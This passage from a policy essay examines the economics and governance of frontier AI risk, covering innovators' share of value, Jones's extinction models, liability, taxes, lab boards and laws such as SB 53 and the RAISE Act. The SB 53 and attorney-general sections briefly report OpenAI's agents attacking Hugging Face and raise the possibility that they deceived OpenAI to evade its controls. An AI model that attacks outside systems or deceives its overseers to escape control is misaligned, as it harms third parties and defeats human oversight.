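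Frontier staff may be more worried than industry researchers in general, at least at some companies. A saved copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people, including 533 at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the time of its listing, so roughly one in ten had signed. Google and Meta have far more employees but many fewer signatures. The count is a poor substitute for a survey, since people who agreed may have been too busy or nervous to sign, although they could sign anonymously, as 267 did. Still, it suggests that companies attract different people or change them in different ways, so an average for "AI experts" might not describe the staff at any of them.

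### Selection or a change of mind

Insiders may differ from outsiders because their work changed them, rather than because they were different when they joined. Bengio's account of his own self-deception is one example, and those who own stock in their company have another reason to think well of it. Some of insiders' views may also reflect better information. Axios noted that laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them.

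Departures can produce the same pattern. A company might hire 1,000 people, 600 of whom expect AI to turn out well. If all 600 stayed for five years while 250 of the other 400 left, the share of optimists on staff would rise from 60% to 80% without anyone changing their mind.

Only repeated surveys of the same people can separate these explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-point scale how important AI will be by 2040. The average forecast rose by 0.20 points among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. Opinions about AI can therefore shift without anyone changing jobs, and by different amounts in different groups. But these forecasts are about how large AI's effects will be, and someone who comes to expect larger effects may become more hopeful or more afraid.

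Safety fellowships could provide a better test. MATS rejects most of its applicants, and many of those it rejects must be almost as strong as those it accepts. Researchers could ask both groups about AI's risks when they apply and again three years later. If those who joined frontier companies were already more confident when they applied, selection would explain the difference. If the groups' views were similar at first and later diverged, the work would be the more likely cause, and hiring a wider range of people would not be enough to keep their views closer to the public's.

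## Private gains compared with public gains and harms

Builders and the public may also see AI differently because they stand to gain and lose different amounts. A founder can make billions from a model, but its users may together gain far more. A catastrophe could kill the founder along with everyone else. Whether self-interest leads builders to take too much risk depends on how these gains and losses compare.

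### How much innovators usually keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that, from 1948 to 2001, innovators in American businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations gave society. Customers got most of the rest through lower prices.

Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of making something. The innovator keeps whatever part of that saving it doesn't pass on to customers through lower prices. He estimated from data on productivity and profits that innovators at first keep about 7% of the saving. He judged that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors copy the innovation.

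Suppose an innovation saves $100 a year forever. Discounted at 9% a year, a rate that reproduces Nordhaus's result, the savings are worth 100/0.09, or about $1,111 today. The innovator's profits start at $7 a year and shrink by 20% a year, so they are worth 7/(0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, which is 2.2% of the total. In general, the innovator's share is *a* × *r*/(*r* + *d*), where *a* is the fraction of the savings the innovator keeps at first, *r* is the discount rate and *d* is the rate at which the profits shrink.

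The 2.2% figure is an average, and some innovators kept much more. It also includes only profits, not employees' salaries and stock, which are a large part of the private return at AI companies.

### Why AI might be different

A company with little competition could keep a larger share. If it kept 30% of the saving at first and lost only 5% of that profit a year, its overall share under the formula would be about 19%. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, which might give them market power. But for now, companies' short leads over rivals and free Chinese models should make extra profits fade quickly. Those profits might last if one company's AI sped up the company's research so much that no rival could catch up.

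How much the public gains depends heavily on what share of the value the companies capture. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic about $1.5 trillion at its November offer price, counting promised shares. If their combined value is 2.2% of what they will create for society, the total is about $107 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. If it is 19%, the total is about $12 trillion, though the founders would be just as rich.

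Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure users' benefits directly. They asked samples of American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly set payment between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user would have needed $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, because growth in the number of users outweighed a slight fall in the average valuation since March.

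Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that users capture most of the value of AI tools, because consumers worldwide spent only about $14.2 billion on them in 2025. Their comparison leaves out business customers and uses revenue rather than profit. OpenAI lost money in 2025, so its investors paid for part of the service its users received.

The benefits are uneven. Half of users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11 or less, while 12% of respondents refused even $500. The estimated total benefit may be too low because of those refusals, or too high if people use AI partly to keep up with others who use it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found a similar effect with social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). Students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves,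 to leave it.

### Labour's share of income

People may gain from AI as customers but lose as workers. In the period Nordhaus studied, most people whom machines replaced eventually found other jobs, so they could benefit from lower prices. If AI can do most jobs, more of the gains could go to shareholders.

American workers' share of nonfarm business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The figure is preliminary and due for revision on 8 December. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6% of income, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

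Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in labour's share of income. Haver Analytics found that this share, adjusted for certain taxes, fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released. As of early 2026, it saw no sign that AI had continued the decline. The economist Brent Neiman considers technological change a leading explanation for the rapid fall over five recent quarters. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reviewed a selection of studies and found the evidence on AI's current effects inconclusive.

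Average pay can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output per worker rises from $100,000 to $130,000 while labour's share drops from 60% to 53%, average pay rises from $60,000 to $68,900. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that in a competitive economy the labour share that gives the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, further automation raises wages. American workers' real hourly pay rose 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, which is so far consistent with automation raising wages. But Autor and Kausik's result assumes competition, and a higher average does little for a translator who can no longer find work.

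### One life in eight billion

Builders' own risk of dying in a catastrophe may not make them careful enough, because each would weigh the loss of one life, or a few, against a very large private gain.

According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. Such figures reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

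Suppose that starting a new AI company earns its founder $1 billion and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies.

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Founder's gain | Given | $1 billion |
| Founder's own expected loss | 0.001 × $10 million | $10,000 |
| World's expected loss | 0.001 × $10 million × 8 billion people | $80 trillion |

The founder gains 100,000 times what they expect to lose, while the world's expected loss is 80,000 times the founder's gain.

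This example assumes that the founder is certain to get the money and that nobody else would have added the same risk, and it ignores future generations. It also uses the American value of a life for everyone. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level, and poorer people can pay less to avoid risks, so some economists would use about $1.6 million a life. Many people would reject the idea that a poor person's life is worth less. Even with the lower figure, the world would lose $13 trillion, which is 13,000 times the founder's gain.

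The public also gains from the new company. At Nordhaus's ratio, $1 billion for the innovator corresponds to about $45 billion for society, which would justify adding a risk of no more than about 1 in 1.8 million. Even this limit is generous, because a new company takes some of its income from competitors who would have served the same customers almost as well.

Builders are even less exposed to harms short of extinction. A very rich person can isolate in comfort during a pandemic, and a model that puts millions of people out of work could raise the value of its owners' shares.

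### What changes the calculation

New medicine could outweigh the risk added by a new AI company. A 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year, so if AI eventually prevented a quarter of those deaths and the new company brought that forward by six months, it would save almost 8 million people. The expected deaths and the lives saved would then be roughly equal, although many of those saved would be old, and the catastrophe would also prevent all future births. But one more company in a crowded field might bring the medicine forward by only a few weeks.

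Concern for others changes the founder's decision much more easily. A founder who values each stranger's life at just $125 has reason to refuse, because 0.001 × $125 × 8 billion is $1 billion. Hardly anyone values a stranger's life at less than that, so greed alone probably doesn't explain why people who fear AI build it. More likely, they accept the replacement argument, though a billion dollars gives them a strong motive to believe it.

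Extra money also matters less to people who already have a lot. Another $1 billion would hardly change the life of a founder who has $20 billion, so even a small risk of dying might outweigh the gain. An engineer about to make their first $10 million may be more willing to take that risk.

Power and fame may not lose their appeal as quickly as money does. They also differ from money in how they benefit the public. A company usually earns money by selling something people want, but the public gains little from one founder rather than another becoming famous for building superintelligence. If founders care about being first, they may take risks that neither their own financial gain nor the public interest would justify.

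### Jones's model of growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a society deciding how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in America at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year.

At first, another year of AI is worth it because the 10% gain in consumption exceeds the expected loss of 6%. That loss is the 1% yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, which is six times consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to their consumption. Once it is worth ten times consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and society should stop using the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss starts at 12%, so society should never use the AI.

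The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a parameter *γ*. At *γ* = 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing. At *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, so the wellbeing that consumption can bring has an upper limit. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and *γ* = 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a 4% chance of extinction.

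In a second version, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| *γ* | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
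| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At *γ* = 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI lengthens lives and society puts much more weight on the future, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because many future generations would benefit. Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the model, so his results are more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for deciding what to do.

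Jones also leaves out an important option, waiting until the AI is safer. About 62 million people, or 0.8% of the population, would die during a year's delay, so that is the most lives AI could have saved in that time. If a year of safety work cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, waiting saves more lives than it loses. This holds however much the people who survive the wait benefit from longer life, as long as each life counts equally. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, because some people survive in the second case.

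### Why a rich founder might accept a different risk

Jones points out that richer people should be less willing to risk their lives for more consumption. His formulas, applied to individuals, show that the difference can be large. The table gives the highest risk of death worth accepting to double one's consumption.

| *γ* | Average American | Founder who consumes 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
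| 1 | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.07% |

If money were all that mattered, a billionaire at *γ* = 2 would be about a hundred times more cautious than an average American. Poor people would have more reason than founders to want AI quickly, if they received some of the gains.

The prospect of a longer life can give older founders a reason to accept more risk from AI. A 60-year-old founder who expects to live another 25 years, and thinks AI could add 25 more, might accept up to a 50% risk of death if they considered only their own years of life. People who agree about the risk can disagree about how fast to develop AI, because a ten-year-old could wait two decades for a safer system and still benefit from it, while the founder might be dead by then.

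A founder who builds frontier AI also makes a choice for everyone else. Someone may reasonably risk their own life for a chance at a cure for ageing, but the founder's choice also puts at risk people who have not agreed to it, such as a ten-year-old child.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI will arrive anyway and works out how much Americans should spend to make it safer. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and people have ten years to reduce that risk. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones counts only people alive today.

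Jones concludes that the United States should spend 15.8% of its GDP on this every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, though in a third of them it was zero because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He told Gilson (2026) that spending should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

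However, the baseline result doesn't seem to pass a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, reducing the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only $33,000 a person. Jones's equations appear to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With the full cost included, his baseline assumptions would justify no spending. If the risk were 5% instead of 1%, they would justify spending about 8% of GDP.

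There is still a good case for spending heavily on safer AI if people count lives other than their own, because it would also protect the 96% of people who live outside the United States. Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

Companies have little financial reason to pay for making everyone safer. A 0.33 percentage point improvement in everyone's safety would be worth about $11 trillion to Americans alone, but no company could charge them for it.

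### Why liability fails for the largest harms

Liability law makes companies more careful by requiring them to pay for the harm they do. It can work well when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an AI agent breaks into a customer's computer. It works badly once the damage exceeds what the company owns, because limited liability shields shareholders from paying the rest.

At $10 million per death, compensation for 110,000 deaths would use up the entire $1.1 trillion that Anthropic's existing shares were worth at the offer price. The money available would be much less, since the share price would collapse after such a disaster. The $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June would cover about 13,000 deaths. Its founders would normally keep what they had already made by selling shares. If everyone died, no one would be left to claim compensation.

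Insurance could fill part of this gap, but Anthropic told investors it might not be able to insure against a catastrophic incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Insurers usually rely on having many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time, and they need data on past losses to set a price. An AI catastrophe could hit millions of policyholders at once, and there has been no such catastrophe to provide that data.

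### Compulsory insurance and punitive damages

Governments could require AI developers to carry insurance before they release a model. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect the model and charge careless companies more. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to about $16 billion in total. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

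Such a limit is far too low to deter the founder in the earlier example. A fair premium for a 0.1% chance of a $16 billion loss would be about $16 million, far less than the $1 billion gain. Compulsory insurance would therefore help mainly with accidents that insurers can afford to cover.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to charge companies for disasters that could have happened. Suppose a model causes $100 million of damage in a way that had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion. The court would add $10 billion in punitive damages, the expected value of the harm that the company could never have paid for.

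This would make companies pay while they still exist, which would give them a reason to prevent near misses. But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 100 times the compensation. The method does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

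### Taxes

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share its costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. A tax that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly.

A tax on profits can share the gains, but it has little effect on the decision to take a risk. If a government took half of the founder's $1 billion, the founder would still gain $500 million for an expected personal loss of $10,000. Only a tax above 99.999% would give a self-interested founder a reason not to take the risk.

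To discourage risk directly, a tax would have to rise with the danger that each company creates, which nobody can measure well. Governments can measure electricity use or computing power, but a tax on those would slow down careful and careless developers alike, and companies might move their data centres abroad. It could still raise money for safety research, as Jones suggested to Gilson when he proposed a tax on AI chips. But his figure of $310 billion a year is about six times OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026, so AI companies could not easily pay the full amount.

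Nordhaus's estimate is also an argument against taxing AI heavily. If the public gets about 98% of the value of an innovation, a tax that stops a useful product hurts the public much more than the company. Governments could instead support valuable uses, such as medical research, and tax or ban the most dangerous training runs.

Taxes have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass many of them by a simple majority. Faivre and Cen point out that most other laws may need a larger majority in the Senate. Governments also already have staff who can collect taxes, but few have enough experts to test a frontier model.

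### Windfall promises and public shares

Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are unlikely. It could also make the race safer, because a company that expects to share in a competitor's success has less reason to cut corners to win. The clause would lower the enmity between teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

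It is hard to make a windfall clause last. OpenAI's profit caps worked much like one, and OpenAI removed them as its need for investors' money grew. A binding contract with outsiders who could sue would be more credible than a company policy. To reduce competitors' wish to win, the clause would also have to benefit them or causes they care about.

Governments could instead take shares in the companies. According to Faivre and Cen, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Altman's proposed American Equity Fund would also spread the gains from owning AI. If the American public had owned 20% of OpenAI and Anthropic at the valuations above, its stake would have been worth about $470 billion, or roughly $1,400 per American.

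An American public fund that owned shares in AI companies would help people whose jobs disappear, because their income from the shares would rise as AI replaced workers. It would not make a founder more careful, since the founder would keep most of the private gain. If the fund's shares carried votes, the government could gain some control over the companies, but it might also hesitate to stop a valuable model because it would profit from it. People in other countries would bear the same risk of catastrophe but receive nothing from the fund.

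### Do donations repay the people at risk?

The Anthropic founders' pledges, the company's Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's assets total about $350 billion at the valuations given earlier. That is a very large sum for charity, but only about $44 for each person in the world. If a life is valued at $10 million, $44 would fairly compensate someone for accepting a 1-in-230,000 chance of death. A 0.1% risk of death would require $10,000 per person, or about $1,600 at the lower value of life that accounts for incomes outside the United States.

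These comparisons treat the donations as cash payments to everyone, but money can do much more good if donors choose well. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that some of the best health charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $350 billion would save 70 million people, compared with 8 million expected deaths from a 0.1% risk of extinction, though those charities could not spend nearly that much as effectively. Donations to AI safety might also prevent some of the deaths that the companies' work makes more likely, but nobody knows how many lives each dollar would save.

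Even very effective donations would not compensate everyone AI puts at risk. A malaria charity may save a child in Nigeria, but it does nothing for a healthy office worker in Brazil who loses a job to AI and faces the same risk of human extinction. Neither of them agreed to the exchange, and neither can claim the money if a founder revokes a pledge to donate.

The pledges reduce the founders' financial incentive to take risks, but not enough to change the result of the earlier calculation. A founder who gives away 80% of $1 billion still keeps $200 million, which is 20,000 times the expected personal loss of $10,000. A founder who believes the other $800 million will save many lives may also feel more justified in taking the risk.

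## Who can restrain or remove the people in charge

Founders who promise to give their money away still decide for themselves how to build AI. To restrain them, someone else must be able to question, overrule or remove them. The table shows who has that power at eight leading developers.

| Company | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Founders' votes | Outside body that has used power over the company or its founder |
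|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The company's board | No special votes | Attorneys general of California and Delaware (restructuring, 2025) |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a majority); shareholders, led by the founders (the rest) | The board | About 61% on general matters | US government (export controls, 2026) |
| SpaceX | Class B holders (five of eight seats); all shareholders (the rest) | Class B holders, in effect Musk | 82.3% | Securities regulator (Musk's posts about Tesla, 2018) |
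| Meta | All shareholders | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | 60.8% | State attorneys general (child safety, 2026) |
| Alphabet | All shareholders | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | 52.7% | Federal court (search monopoly, 2024) |
| DeepSeek | Shareholders, in effect Liang | In effect only Liang, unless the state steps in | 67.4%, if votes follow shares | Chinese regulators (registration, 2026) |
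| MiniMax | Shareholders, with one vote per share for independent directors | The board | About 60% | Chinese regulators (registration, 2026) |
| Zhipu | All shareholders | The board | About 30% | Chinese regulators, who must approve its Shanghai listing |

Founders hold most of the votes on general matters at six of these companies, the exceptions being OpenAI and Zhipu. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can replace directors who refuse to restrain a chief executive. But the Foundation's directors and the trustees choose their own successors, so the public cannot vote them out if they fail to act.

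The American bodies in the last column acted under laws on charities, exports, investors, children and competition. None had the job of deciding whether the people in charge were fit to build frontier AI. Chinese regulators can object before a release, but there is no public sign that they vet founders' fitness either.

A board can more easily remove a founder who doesn't control the votes, but it may not be able to keep that founder out. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which supplies chips to most American developers, but he holds no shares with extra votes. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, during a national security scandal, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump and Vice President Vance then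 pressed the directors, who had reinstated Huang by 23 November. The directors gave way to a government that decides where Nvidia can sell its chips, much as OpenAI's directors gave way to staff and a large investor in 2023.

### The main outside restraints

| Restraint | What it can demand | Largest penalty | Does it reach individuals? | Must a developer get permission to start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
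| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a list of large owners | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | No | No, but it must file a disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | No, but it must notify the Commission |
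| US securities law | Accurate information for investors | Damages, fines, bans from running listed companies, prison | Yes | No |
| State attorneys general | Documents, testimony, changes in conduct | Depends on the law and the court | Sometimes | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, outside audits, a board committee | None | No | No |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Because a model can be dangerous before its release, they must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from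 models they use internally.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or roughly what OpenAI takes in every ten minutes at its recent rate of revenue.

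The law largely punishes companies for breaking their own promises. A demanding framework is easier to violate than a vague one, so a company worried about fines might promise less. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework, but no official has to approve the change.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents caused no reported deaths when they attacked Hugging Face, so the attack might not qualify on that ground. It could still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, as long as this happened outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

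The public will learn little from these reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. In Bovens's terms, the law creates a forum of state officials who can question a developer and impose small consequences, but the people at risk will mostly not see what the developer tells them.

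### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law copies much of SB 53 but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to the final text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make further rules. If the office uses that power well, it could keep the law up to date without waiting for the legislature.

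The act comes closer than SB 53 to controlling who can enter the field. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. But the act gives the office no explicit power to reject a developer because its owners are unfit or its plans are unsafe. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid costs.

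The statement must name anyone who owns at least 5% of a private developer, or at least 50% of a publicly traded one. If ownership means a share of the company's value, the rule would leave out Musk, Zuckerberg and Brockman, whose stakes are too small. A rule based on voting power would be much better at identifying who is in charge.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across society. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

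The act as adopted also gives the European Commission much stronger powers than either state has. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or about $390 million for OpenAI based on its 2025 revenue. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold, but doesn't need approval to train it. These powers cover what a company sells in the EU, so a developer could respond by keeping its most dangerous model for internal use in California.

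### Securities law and state attorneys general

Directors and executives who sign a misleading prospectus can be personally liable to investors, and courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from running listed companies. Such a bar is one of the few ways an American court could remove a founder whom shareholders cannot outvote. But securities law mainly requires companies to tell investors the truth. The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus make it harder for investors to claim that the company hid the danger, but they don't stop it from building the technology.

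The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy policies. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported the demands in October.

State attorneys general have gone further. California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September over the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity risks, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI had created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleged that the attack was "entirely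 foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

California sued four months after the attack, which is quick by legal standards. The case could show whether courts will apply older, broader laws to dangerous testing that injures nobody. The state had a strong financial reason not to sue. The Los Angeles Times reported that industry-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

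### Protection for people who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously and send monthly updates to those who do. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors and officers, except those accused in them.

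An employee who sues only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Courts can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

These protections would probably have covered Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, but not Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects people who report suspected violations of the law, so a pretraining researcher who discovers something dangerous but legal has much less protection. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to the press, or compensate people who resign in protest and lose their unvested stock.

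The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. A Utah bill would have given whistleblowers at AI developers a right to sue, but it failed in 2026.

### Washington's promises and proposals

Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026, and most federal action had targeted the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

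On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It has no penalties and gives the government no new power to block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'*. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that Musk compared the accord to "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than each company grading its own.

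The value of the audits will depend on who controls them. In *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) argued that outside evaluators need access, independence, resources and expertise, and that they should search for unknown problems and match their scrutiny to the risk. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluators can press them to be lenient, and one that controls access can veto any investigation. The paper cites Enron, whose auditors missed fraud partly because they were too close to its management. It also recommends at least six months of testing before release, even for the models of 2023. Meeting that standard would require a much slower pace than Google's with Gemini 4.

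The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force. Lau and colleagues reported that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes.

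Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their incoming committee chairs have promised subpoenas and investigations. These could put AI executives under oath without a new law. Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.

### Licences in other dangerous fields

In some other dangerous fields, American law requires permission before anyone starts, and lets a regulator exclude individuals.

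| Field | Permission to start | Checks on individuals | Power to remove individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A licence to build and run a reactor | Reactor operators must pass examinations and hold a licence | The regulator can ban people from licensed work |
| Banking | A charter, and approval to take control of an existing bank | Regulators vet directors and senior executives at new or troubled banks | Regulators can remove people and ban them from banking |
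| Medicine | A licence to practise | Every doctor must qualify | A medical board can suspend or revoke a licence |
| Frontier AI | None | None | None specific to AI |

Bank regulation is probably the best model for AI. One person's recklessness can bring down a bank and hurt people who never dealt with it, so regulators examine anyone who wants to control one. An AI regulator could similarly approve or reject anyone who would hold most of a developer's votes, and the executives who authorise its largest training runs. Musk incorporated X.AI in 2023 without having to show any official that he was fit to run it. Under this system he would have needed approval, and the regulator could have considered his 2018 settlement of charges that he misled investors.

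Licensing every researcher, as medicine does with doctors, would make less sense. Medical schools broadly agree on what a safe doctor must know, but nobody has an equivalent test of whether someone can train a superhuman system safely. An engineer who works on one small part of a model may also be unable to judge whether the whole model is dangerous.

Licensing might protect the companies that already have licences, because a new competitor would have to satisfy a regulator who knows only the established firms. Regulators also have limited expertise and information, which is one reason Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with broad safety principles, closely supervising how companies apply them, and urgently hiring and training regulators. They expected detailed rules to become more suitable later. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they quickly go out of date, and companies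 can follow the wording while missing the purpose.

Governments can also weaken a licensing system after creating it, and the system protects the public only while the regulator is willing to refuse licences. In November 2026, California and other states objected to federal proposals to reduce oversight of building, running and dismantling nuclear reactors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Confronts Trump Administration’s Continued Attempts to Prioritize Industry* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

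### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

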